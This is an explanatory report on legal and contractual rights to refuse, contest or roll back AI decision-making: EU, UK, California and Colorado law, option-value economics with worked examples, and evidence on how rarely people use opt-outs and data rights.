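# Formal rights to reverse AI adoption that nobody exercises in practice

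## What does it mean to reverse AI adoption, and which laws give a right to do it?

Reversing AI adoption means undoing, wholly or in part, a decision to let an AI system do work that people or older software used to do. A bank customer can ask for a person to review a refused loan, an office worker can switch off the assistant in a word processor, and a hospital can let its licence for a diagnostic tool lapse. A *right to reverse* is any right, given by law, contract or product settings, to refuse AI use, stop it, or return to the earlier way of working. Governments and companies that describe AI adoption as reversible rely on such rights, even where hardly anyone uses them.

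Suppose a woman in Lyon applies online for a car loan. Software scores her application and rejects it within seconds, and no loan officer sees it. EU data-protection law gives her the right to have a person at the lender intervene, to give her side and to contest the refusal. The refusal email mentions these rights near the bottom, but she never replies. She may not have read that far, she may have assumed that a loan officer would only repeat the score, or a second bank may have lent her the money by that evening. In each case, the lender's records would contain the same refusal and no request for review.

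Yet whether her right was useful depends on which explanation is true. It did nothing for her if she never learned of it, but if she had a better offer, she lost nothing by not using it, and the chance that some applicants would complain may have made the lender more careful about its scoring.

### Opt-out, human review and rollback

Talk of reversing AI tends to run together three acts that different parties perform.

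An *opt-out* is a person's refusal of AI or data use that goes ahead unless the person objects, usually before or during the use. When a borrower opts out of automated lending decisions, the lender must decide that borrower's application some other way, but it keeps using the software for everyone else's.

*Human review* means that a person reconsiders one decision that AI made or shaped. The individual asks for it and the organisation supplies the reviewer, while the system stays in use. If the woman in Lyon had asked for a review and won, she would have got her loan, but the same software would still have assessed the next applicant.

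A *rollback* happens when an organisation or authority withdraws an AI system it has already deployed. The lender can decide on a rollback, and a regulator or court can force one, but a customer can do neither. Rollback is the only one of these acts that removes the system. A right to human review doesn't show that AI adoption is reversible, because human review presupposes that the AI is still in place.

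People can also hold a right without being able to use it. A right is a *usable option* when its holder knows of it, can afford to use it, and can use it in time to get a working alternative. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. The woman in Lyon might know her rights but find that a review takes six weeks when the seller wants payment by Friday. Or the lender may have laid off its loan officers two years earlier and so have no *fallback*, meaning the staff, tools and procedures that can do the work without the AI. A lender that kept its staff may still lack a fallback through *deskilling*, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work.

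People and firms may stay with a product because of *switching costs*, which are the money, time, effort and risk of moving to an alternative. *Lock-in* occurs when these costs keep users with a product they would otherwise leave. A *default* is what happens to people who make no choice; in the Lyon case, the machine's refusal stands. The *exercise rate* of a right is the share of its holders who use it in a given period. If 3 of 1,000 holders make a request in a year, the rate is 0.3 percent. *Option value* is the expected gain from being able to change course after learning more, and it can be positive even when the exercise rate turns out to be zero.

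### Claims that AI adoption is reversible

Jeff Bezos's 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders divided decisions into one-way and two-way doors, now the favourite image of reversibility in business. One-way doors call for slow deliberation. Most decisions, Bezos wrote, are "changeable, reversible", and a small group can make them quickly because they can be undone if the result is bad. The letter was about business decisions in general, so it supports adopting AI quickly only if adoption can be reversed, which is the question at issue here.

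Governments make a more procedural version of the claim. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government in January 2025, recommended that the public sector "Scan, Pilot, Scale", meaning that it should look for promising tools, try them on a small scale, evaluate them, and roll out those that work. The reassurance comes from the pilot stage, since a department can drop a pilot that disappoints. The White House budget office went further in April 2025. Its Memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies, at least on paper, to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum risk-management practices.

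All of these concern what the adopting organisation can do, and they offer nothing to the borrower, benefit claimant or employee affected. They also differ in when the return is supposed to happen, which affects how believable it is. During a pilot, the old way of working still runs alongside the new one, so going back costs little. When the organisation scales up, it stops paying for both. A successful pilot therefore shows that the tool worked and that the organisation could have stopped at that point, but it is weak evidence about stopping three years later.

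### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Six bodies of law come closest to giving individuals a right against AI decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018. The United Kingdom kept that article when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and Colorado's legislature passed SB 26-189. The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold online or by telephone adds a right to reach a human.

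| Law | Who holds the right | What triggers it | What it undoes | Main exceptions or limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person whom the decision concerns | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | That decision | Contract necessity, authorisation by law, explicit consent | In force; amendment pending |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The person whom the decision concerns | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | That decision, if the human reviewer changes it | No general ban; strict limits remain for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
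| California's automated-decision rules | California residents, including workers and job applicants | Technology that replaces human judgement in decisions on lending, housing, education, work or healthcare | Use of the technology on that person | A business can offer a human appeal instead; some hiring, admissions and work-allocation tools are exempt | Existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
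| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The consumer whom the decision concerns | A consequential automated decision | That decision, if the human reviewer changes it | No opt-out | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, oversight duties | Nobody individually; makers and users of the system owe the duties | Use of a high-risk AI system | An output, or the running of the system, if the overseer steps in | Systems outside the high-risk categories | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
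| EU AI Act, right to explanation | The person adversely affected | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system's output | Nothing; the person gets reasons | Critical infrastructure; cases that other EU law already covers | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
| EU distance financial services directive | Consumers | A trader's use of online tools such as chatbots | The need to deal with the machine | After signing, only in justified cases | Since June 2026 |

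Article 22 of the GDPR is the oldest of these provisions and the most misread. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, and that a breach exists whether or not anyone invokes it. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, can suggest instead that each person must claim the right. The court also held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on the score.

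So the woman in Lyon has two layers of protection. The first bars her lender from automating the refusal unless it can show that the decision is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it, or that she gave explicit consent. She does not have to do anything to get this protection, so a low exercise rate does not weaken it, though poor enforcement would. The second layer applies if the lender relies on the contract or on her consent. It gives her the right to human intervention, to state her view and to contest the decision, but these rights protect her only if she writes back to use them.

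The European Commission wants to change the balance between the two. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, describes the package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the Commission tabled on 19 November 2025. The Commission's version of Article 22 dropped the language of a right and provided that solely automated decisions "may be" taken "only where" one of the existing conditions holds. "Only where" still forbids all other such decisions, so the new wording matters less than it seems, and it could even be read as writing the SCHUFA ruling into the statute. The larger change was that a lender could call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Regulators have so far read "necessary" much more strictly, so that having a loan officer available counts against the lender.

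National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. In a later compromise text, from May, the Council of the EU (2026) restored the "right not to be subject". But the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts, appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts, which is that a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) could automate a decision even if a human could take it. The same draft preserves the right to human intervention. If that combination became law, it would weaken the layer of protection that applies without a request and leave more to the layer that people have to invoke themselves.

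None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Final talks cannot start until the Parliament has a position too, according to White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and it still had none four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

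Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposed. For decisions that use ordinary personal data, the new articles drop the general prohibition and permit automation subject to safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British applicant in the same position as the one in Lyon would have these safeguards but very little protection from a prohibition. A rule close to the old ban still applies to sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. Ministers can also change the scope of the right without a new act of Parliament, by making regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

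Of these jurisdictions, only California offers a true opt-out from automated decisions, and its agency narrowed the rule considerably before adopting it. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) traces the changes. Early drafts covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final text covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Early drafts also covered decisions about "access to" services, which was broad enough to include a navigation app that directs someone to a hospital. The final rules cover only the provision or denial of the service itself, and they do not cover advertising or insurance underwriting.

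A business covered by the rules can still avoid offering the opt-out in two ways. The first is to involve a person in the decision. Francis and Gluck call the standard for this relatively high: the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. A business that meets this standard is no longer using the regulated technology. The second is to keep the decision fully automated and offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it, in which case the business need not honour opt-outs for that use. The business therefore chooses whether residents can refuse an automated decision beforehand or appeal it afterwards. Residents get whichever right is cheaper for the business to provide, and for a firm with many decisions and few complaints that will probably be the appeal.

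The first of these exits also exists in Europe. The GDPR and the UK articles apply only when no human takes a meaningful part in the decision, yet much workplace AI ranks, drafts or recommends and leaves the final decision to an employee. However closely the employee follows the system, people affected by such decisions have no claim under these provisions unless they can show that the employee's involvement was a formality, which is hard to show from outside. Lawmakers can choose a broader test. Francis and Gluck contrast California's privacy rules with the employment regulations of the state's Civil Rights Council, which apply even when a human makes the final decision, provided that the automated system influenced it. However, the Council's regulations are anti-discrimination rules and give no right to refuse the system.

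Colorado's first AI statute, from 2024, covered more areas than California's rules do, including insurance, legal services and essential government services. The state's newer law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and provides human review but no opt-out, so Coloradans who would rather avoid the software have to go through it before they can object.

The AI Act comes closest to using the language of reversal. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a human overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. But the overseer works for the organisation. The person affected by the decision has a right to a clear explanation of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. That explanation may support a complaint under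 another law, but it does not itself change the outcome.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a second bill in the Commission's package, also postponed these duties. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the political agreement to May 2026, after a failed attempt in April. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI within products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were running late. The right to explanation attaches to the listed uses, so it has little to apply to until the rules that classify them take effect.

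The directive on distance financial services is more modest than the others. Unlike them, it lets a consumer dealing with a chatbot or robo-adviser ask for a person before signing anything, without waiting for a bad decision or proving that it was automated. After signing, the right applies only in justified cases. The consumer can speak to a person in the language of the pre-contract information, but the right doesn't affect the lender's scoring model.

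### Whether an individual can reverse adoption itself

No provision in the table lets an individual take an AI system out of use. The strongest individual remedies are California's opt-out, which frees one person from one use of the system, and the GDPR's right to contest, which reopens one decision.

An individual can, however, start a rollback. Anyone in the EU may complain to a data-protection authority, which can ban the processing. Under the AI Act, people will also be able to complain to the bodies that supervise the market, which can order a system's withdrawal. The SCHUFA ruling began with one person whom a bank had refused a loan, and it now binds scoring companies and lenders throughout the EU. It limited how heavily lenders may rely on a score without a legal ground, though it left credit scoring in place. One applicant's case therefore changed the position of millions of people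 who had never used their rights, which is a reason to be careful about judging such rights by how many people invoke them.

An individual right to human review also preserves some human skill within an organisation, because the organisation must employ someone able to do the reviews. How much skill it preserves depends on how many people ask for review. Suppose a lender turns down 100,000 applications a year and 300 applicants ask for review. Two or three competent reviewers could handle those requests, but they could not take over the other 99,700 cases if the lender suddenly had to withdraw its software. A right to human review that is seldom used can therefore work well for the people who invoke it while doing almost nothing to keep the system as a whole reversible.

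Refusing the use of one's data may also come too late, because a model may already have absorbed the data in training. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, deals with sensitive data that a model has memorised. The developer should remove such data, but where removal would mean re-engineering the model, it may instead prevent the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. Under the draft, some uses of data would therefore be contained rather than fully undone, because undoing them would take unreasonable effort.

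A refusal may not last, either. According to the same draft, websites often ask again on each visit, and people may consent just to stop the requests. The draft concerned cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors, but a company can repeat any request for data. The Council of the EU's May text would have made sites wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again. Rijo reports that by October the wait was down to four months.

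The power to reverse adoption therefore stays with the organisation that adopted the system and the authorities above it. A company doesn't need a law to switch off its own software, but it may need a supplier that will release its data, a contract it can end, and people who still know how to do the work. EU rules on switching cloud providers partly address the first two.

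## When is the ability to reverse a decision worth something?

In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests and roads worked out how to put a value on being able to change course.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, and its environmental costs become clearer with time. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still choose to build next year, knowing more about those costs. Waiting therefore has a value in addition to whatever the undeveloped land yields, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), examined a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

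The usual mistake in such cases is to replace uncertain future outcomes with their averages and compare those. This ignores the chance to learn more before deciding, so it favours building. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, had made this mistake. But as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*, the original paper treated irreversibility as reducing a project's benefits, so a good enough project should still go ahead at once.

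Business investment has the same structure. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected net gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain in today's money is $386. The flexibility is worth the difference, $86. Pindyck argues that a firm that builds now gives up its option to wait and should count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost.

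Pindyck later developed the theory with Avinash Dixit in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), and Fisher showed that their option value has the same mathematical form as the environmental one. Option value is the difference between the average outcome someone can expect if they learn more before choosing and the average outcome they can expect if they choose now. Learning first lets them take the best course in each possible future, while choosing now commits them to the one course that is best on average. Option value is never negative, and it is zero if they learn nothing new or if what they learn would not change their choice.

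Estimates of option value vary a good deal. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports simulations in which a firm could do best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to price the forests' benefits to other countries. People seem to respond to option value. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports that subjects who expected more information took more reversible positions.

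Most of this work values the chance to wait before an irreversible step. A right to reverse comes after the step, but the same reasoning applies, and McDonald and Siegel used theirs for scrapping a project as well as starting one. The reasoning also explains why arguments for rapid adoption depend so heavily on the word "reversible". *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows that if a firm could fully undo an investment, uncertainty would give it no reason to delay. Anyone who overstates the reversibility of AI adoption therefore dismisses much of the case for caution without answering it.

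The option to reverse a decision has value only under four conditions. The outcome has to be uncertain, because an organisation that knew its system would fail would not install it. Information has to arrive while it can still change the decision, and an alternative has to exist at that point. The organisation also has to act on what it learns.

The formal models assume this last condition. Arrow and Fisher's planner and Pindyck's firm always choose the better course once they know which it is. Real organisations are less reliable, and the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned in 2004 against calling every staged decision an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) summarises their argument as requiring a credible right, a limit to the possible loss, and a real decision to make later.

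### The value of a right to reverse

A short formula brings these conditions together:

V = q × b × (L − c), for c below L

The right to reverse adds V = bq(L − c) to the expected value of adopting when c is less than L. Here b is the chance that adoption goes badly, q is the chance that reversal happens when it is warranted, L is the loss from continuing a failed adoption, and c is the cost of reversing. An organisation that reverses a failed adoption incurs c but avoids L, so it saves L − c. Multiplying by b and q accounts for how often adoption goes badly and how often the organisation then reverses it. If c is equal to or greater than L, reversal saves nothing and V is zero.

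Suppose a benefits office is considering software to assess claims. With probability 0.7, the software works well and the office gains 10 units. With probability 0.3, the software makes bad decisions and the office loses 30. If the office could not reverse the decision, the expected value of adoption would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the office should leave the work with its caseworkers.

If reversal is free and certain, it adds 1 × 0.3 × 30 = 9, which raises the value of adoption from −2 to 7. People have this situation in mind when they call adoption a two-way door.

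Now suppose that reversal costs 12, because the office would have to rehire and retrain, and that the office has only a 5 percent chance of withdrawing failing software. The right adds 0.05 × 0.3 × 18 = 0.27. Adoption is then worth −1.73, so it is a mistake again, although the office has the same right on paper. At this cost of reversal, q must exceed about 0.37 for adoption to have a positive value.

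Here, the low chance of reversal (q) reduces the value of adoption more than c does. Adoption would be worth 3.4 if reversal were certain and c stayed at 12, but −1.55 if c fell to zero and q stayed at 0.05. Because the formula multiplies its terms, lowering c does very little for an office that will hardly ever reverse. Defaults can keep q low, while supplier contracts and lost skills can raise c.

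The cost of going back may also grow. In the table, it starts at 12 and rises by 6 a year as caseworkers leave and other systems come to depend on the software.

| Years before the office reverses | Cost of reversing (c) | Value added if reversal is certain | Value added if q is 0.05 | Value q must exceed for adoption to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5.4 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 18 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
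| 2 | 24 | 1.8 | 0.09 | No value is enough |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | No value is enough |

After three years the option to reverse is worthless, because reversing costs as much as carrying on. But it stops justifying adoption earlier. If the office will discover a failure only after two years, the option adds just 1.8 even if the office is certain to reverse, which is less than the shortfall of 2.

The formula compares adopting with a right to reverse against adopting without one, but the office can also decline to adopt, which is worth 0. Compared with declining, free and certain reversal gains the office 7, not 9, and 7 is also the option value under Fisher's definition. The reversal right that the formula values at 0.27 is worth nothing by this measure, because an office that decided well would not adopt with or without it.

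The exercise rate is easy to confuse with q, but it also depends on how often the software fails. If 1,000 offices like this one have the right to withdraw the software, it fails in 300 of them, and q is 0.05, then only 15 withdraw it and the exercise rate is 1.5 percent. If better software fails in only 15 of the 1,000 offices and all 15 withdraw it, the exercise rate is the same. With c at 12, the right adds 0.27 per office in both cases. But adopting the better software is worth 9.67 per office and no office keeps software that has failed, whereas adopting the worse software is a mistake that leaves 285 offices running a system they should have dropped. The two cases can't be told apart from the exercise rate without also knowing how often adoption goes wrong.

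The example so far has assumed that the office bears the whole loss. In practice, claimants bear much of the harm when software wrongly refuses them. Suppose that 20 of the 30 falls on claimants and that the office counts only its own 10. Withdrawing the software would cost the office 12 and spare it a loss of only 10, so it keeps the software, even though withdrawal would save 18 overall. Its q is then zero, but not because of ignorance or inertia. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find a related problem in their model of adoption, where firms that ignore part of the damage they do to society adopt inefficiently.

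The formula also leaves out mistaken reversals, in which an office withdraws software that was working. In the example, the office then loses the gain of 10 and spends 12 on going back, for a total loss of 22. Even an office that caught every real failure would lose the whole benefit of adoption if it also withdrew good software about 22 percent of the time. An office that is quick to reverse therefore needs to be good at telling failure from temporary early problems.

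The formula also assumes that reversal is complete and that no harm comes before it. A real office would suffer part of the loss before noticing, and some claimants could not get back what they had lost. The formula treats q and c as independent, though a high cost will usually make reversal less likely. It leaves out discounting, attitudes to risk, and any influence the threat of reversal has on a supplier. It also takes b as known, though an organisation adopting a new technology may have very little idea how likely the adoption is to go badly.

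### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the technology policy scholar David Collingridge, centers on that kind of ignorance. Its best-known sentence is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design and use people could easily have changed in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

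The evidence that would justify reversal arrives while c is rising towards L. In the first month, c is low but the benefits office has no reason to go back. By the third year it may have an excellent reason, but c may be so high that going back gains nothing. Collingridge used a similar measure, which he called "control cost". Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this meant the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He also cared about how long it takes to discover a mistake and correct it.

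Time can also lower q. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival build up around it. For the benefits office, these might include the supplier, the managers who sponsored the software, and staff whose job is now to run it. Genus and Stirling, drawing on Collingridge's work, add that experts committed to a technology can shield it from criticism, and that competition can narrow everyone's attention to improving the same technology, so that fewer people look for alternatives.

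Collingridge thought the dilemma could be escaped, and much of his advice amounts to keeping c low. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options available and preferring many small units to a few large ones. He favoured options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how much it would cost to correct a mistake. An office following this advice might permanently leave some claims with caseworkers, or buy from two suppliers. Either would cost more every year, because flexible arrangements give up economies of scale.

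Critics say the division between early and late is too neat. Genus and Stirling cite work by Kiran, who argues that people from several disciplines can reshape a technology while it is still developing and they already know something about it. That seems right for much software, which suppliers revise constantly. Not every cost of reversal rises, either. Switching AI suppliers could get cheaper as their products become more alike, even while going back to caseworkers gets more expensive. The dilemma is most serious where the alternative to the AI is human work that the organisation has stopped paying for.

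### The costs of waiting

If reversal gets harder with time, an organisation could delay adoption until it knows more, but it would miss any benefits in the meantime. The firm in Pindyck's example should build its factory at once if it costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting a year outweigh the chance of avoiding a bad investment. A benefits office that postpones good software may leave claimants waiting longer for their money.

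The status quo may also be doing lasting harm. The OECD points out that postponing emissions controls avoids spending that might prove unnecessary, but the warming that continues in the meantime may also be irreversible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, reports a mixed result on pausing for safety research. Pausing early protects against early hazards, while pausing later lets researchers use stronger models and leaves less time for their findings to go out of date.

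Moreover, nobody learns anything by waiting if the information comes only from use. Fisher and Hanemann called this situation "dependent learning" and accepted that it strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. But Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental harm was usually different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. For them, the case for development depended on two factual questions: whether the information really comes only from development, and how much development it takes to get it.

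Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that information about AI's harms often comes only from use. When regulators learn about harms from real-world adoption, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner and lets society respond sooner. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. This is a serious objection to simply waiting, since benchmarks can't measure how a decade of AI tutoring affects schoolchildren.

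Gans adds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is potentially reversible, but this depends heavily on q. Early adoption may reveal a harm promptly, but with q at 0.05 the discovery will rarely lead to a withdrawal. A version of the argument holds even when adoption is irreversible. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers cases in which only an irreversible commitment yields the information. The extra reason for caution can then vanish, leaving the ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses. For the benefits office, that comparison is −2 against 0, so it still should not adopt.

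Acemoglu and Lensman find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about a technology's risks over time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and assume that nobody can scale a technology back once it has spread. They recommend a cap on how much it can grow in each period, which regulators adjust as evidence comes in. Slow growth preserves the option of stopping at the current level, which matters more when going back is impossible.

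A pilot applies the same idea within one organisation. Suppose the benefits office tries the software on a tenth of its claims while caseworkers handle the rest. A failure costs the office 3, and stopping costs almost nothing because the old system is still running. If the trial succeeds, the office extends the software to every claim. Leaving aside the cost of the trial and the delay, this plan is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, compared with 3.4 for full adoption with certain reversal at a cost of 12. Tewari, an investor whose paper offers a model but no field data, finds that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

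The figure of 6.1 is correct only if the trial reveals every failure. A trial on a tenth of the claims may well be enough to expose wrongful refusals, but it won't expose problems that appear only after the caseworkers have left. The office's only protection against those problems is its right to reverse the adoption.

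## How often do people refuse AI or use their data rights?

Few organisations publish how many people refuse their AI systems. Data rights have existed for longer, and California makes large companies report how often people use those rights.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what personal data a business holds on them, demand its deletion, and opt out of its sale. Regulations under the act require any business that handles the data of 10 million or more Californians in a year to publish how many requests it received and how many it granted. Corren (2024), in *Gaining or Losing Control?*, gathered these reports from 137 firms for 2020 and 121 for 2021. The regulator had published no list of the firms that had to report. Almost all of the firms had removed their 2020 figures from their websites, so Corren recovered most of those figures from the Internet Archive.

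Roughly 80 percent of the firms received no more than 10,000 requests a year under each right. Among 10 million consumers, that means at most 0.1 percent used a given right each year. In 2021, three-quarters of the firms reported 1,000 or fewer requests from people asking what data the firm held.

| Requests received in 2021 | Right to know (share of firms) | Right to delete (share of firms) | Right to opt out of sale (share of firms) |
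|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or fewer | 76% | 64% | 59% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| More than 100,000 | 6% | 10% | 11% |

People used the opt-out only a little more than the other two rights, which Corren finds surprising because it is the easiest to use. A firm that sells data must put a clear opt-out link on its website and can't make people open an account or prove who they are. For the other rights, a firm may send people to a web form, an email address or a telephone line.

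Corren counts firms that gave no opt-out figure as having received no requests. In 2020 there were 48 such firms, of which 39 said the opt-out did not apply to them because they did not sell personal data and 9 gave no explanation. Without these firms, the share with 10,000 or fewer opt-outs falls from about 75 percent to about 60 percent, and the 2021 figures change by a similar amount. More than one in six of the remaining firms received over 100,000. The low opt-out figures therefore partly reflect companies, including Google and Meta, whose users had no opt-out from sale to use.

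### What the Californian figures count

These calculations use the reporting threshold of 10 million consumers, and firms don't have to publish their actual numbers. Most of the firms presumably have more, especially those whose reports cover the whole United States or the world, which would put their true rates below 0.1 percent. Corren therefore calls the estimate conservative.

For smaller firms, the standard calculation could instead give too low a rate, because nobody seems to check which firms have to report. The chat service Discord reported more than 14 million deletion requests for 2020, then published nothing for 2021. Corren suspects that Discord had found it had fewer than 10 million users in California and so didn't have to report. If a firm with 2 million customers received 8,000 requests, its exercise rate would be 0.4 percent, five times the 0.08 percent that the standard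 calculation gives by dividing by 10 million.

Request counts vary widely between companies. Oracle reported more than 88 million requests for 2020, the highest figure in the data. Nearly 85 million of them were tied to browser cookies, and about 17,300 included details such as a name or address. Oracle may have counted the same person many times or included automatic signals from browsers. Microsoft reported about 2.85 million deletion requests from Californians in 2020, while its subsidiary LinkedIn reported two and Google reported 276.

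Microsoft reported 10,000 times as many deletion requests from Californians as Google did, probably because the companies were counting different things. Microsoft has a privacy dashboard where users can inspect and delete their data, and it may have counted each use. TikTok's report for 2021 left out everyone who had used the app's own buttons for downloading data or deleting an account. When a company provides such buttons, its published number can miss most of the people who exercised the right.

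These are also rates per company. Suppose a Californian deals with 100 large firms, and each firm receives requests from 0.1 percent of its consumers a year. The average person would then make one request every ten years, and as many as a tenth of the population could be using a right somewhere in a given year. Surveys find far more users than the company reports suggest. Cisco's 2024 *Consumer Privacy Survey*, which covers a dozen countries, found that 36 percent of respondents had asked an organisation about the data it held on them, up from 28 percent a year earlier. People overstate this kind of thing in surveys, but probably not by the factor of several hundred needed to explain the whole gap.

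Requests have become more common since 2021. DataGrail, which sells software for handling them, reported that the number its clients received rose by 246 percent between 2021 and 2023. Its clients are not a random sample, and the company profits from the impression that requests are rising rapidly. Even growth that large would raise a rate of 0.1 percent only to about 0.35 percent.

England's health service offers a cleaner comparison because it knows how many patients it has. About 5 percent of them have opted out of having their confidential records used for research and planning. This is a running total, not an annual rate, and it grew unevenly. More than a million people opted out in June 2021 alone, after news spread of a plan to collect records from family doctors in a central database. The government postponed the plan that summer. The opt-out rate in May 2021 would have been a poor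 guide to how many people were prepared to use the right a month later.

Firms also refuse some requests. Corren found that in both years the average firm granted 74 percent of requests to know and 70 percent of requests to delete. Firms that received many requests granted a larger share than firms that received few. The regulations do not require firms to say why they refused, and some refusals may have been proper, for instance where the firm could not verify who was asking.

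### Attempts that leave no record

Companies' figures do not include people who give up halfway through a form. *Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026) examines the opt-out processes of 38 companies for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. Fifteen were data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who mostly have no dealings with them. The others were nine large technology companies, six sellers of surveillance technology, four social media companies and four dating apps.

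The researchers used earlier research, state laws and enforcement cases to list manipulative design features, then looked for them in each opt-out process and saved screenshots. They found eight main patterns. Some companies had no clear way to opt out of data sales, or had a form but did not clearly link to it from the homepage or privacy policy. Others made people fill in several separate forms, log in first, or pay for a subscription before they could refuse. Some used confusing wording, hid important information in the design of the page, or ticked boxes in advance. Others made deceptive statements about the opt-out and whether it had worked.

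Several companies, mainly location data brokers, also asked for the advertising identifier of the person's phone, a long string of characters in the phone's settings that many owners will never have seen. Kraczon and Sherman do not consider the demand manipulative in itself, since the broker may have no other way to find the right record.

EPIC campaigns for stricter privacy law, and the researchers chose both the companies and the criteria. The study also did not test how many people abandon these forms, so it can't show how much the obstacles reduce the share of people who exercise their rights. It does show why the published counts are hard to interpret, since someone who has to submit three forms may be counted as three requests, while someone who closes the page at the login screen isn't counted at all. A person who reads a false confirmation may also believe they have exercised a right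 when the company is still selling their data.

### Face scans at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, uses facial recognition to check travellers' identities. At the standard checkpoint, a camera photographs the traveller, and software compares the picture with the photograph on their passport or driving licence. By May 2025 the TSA had introduced the programme at more than 250 airports and planned to extend it to over 430. The agency describes the scan as voluntary. If a traveller declines, an officer at the checkpoint compares their face with the document photograph by eye.

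That makes it one of the simplest AI opt-outs anywhere, but the TSA does not appear to have published how many people use it. The closest figure to an official rate comes from Delta Air Lines, which said in 2018 that fewer than 2 percent of customers were opting out of face scans at its international terminal in Atlanta. Delta was advertising a new service at the time and did not say how many customers knew they could decline.

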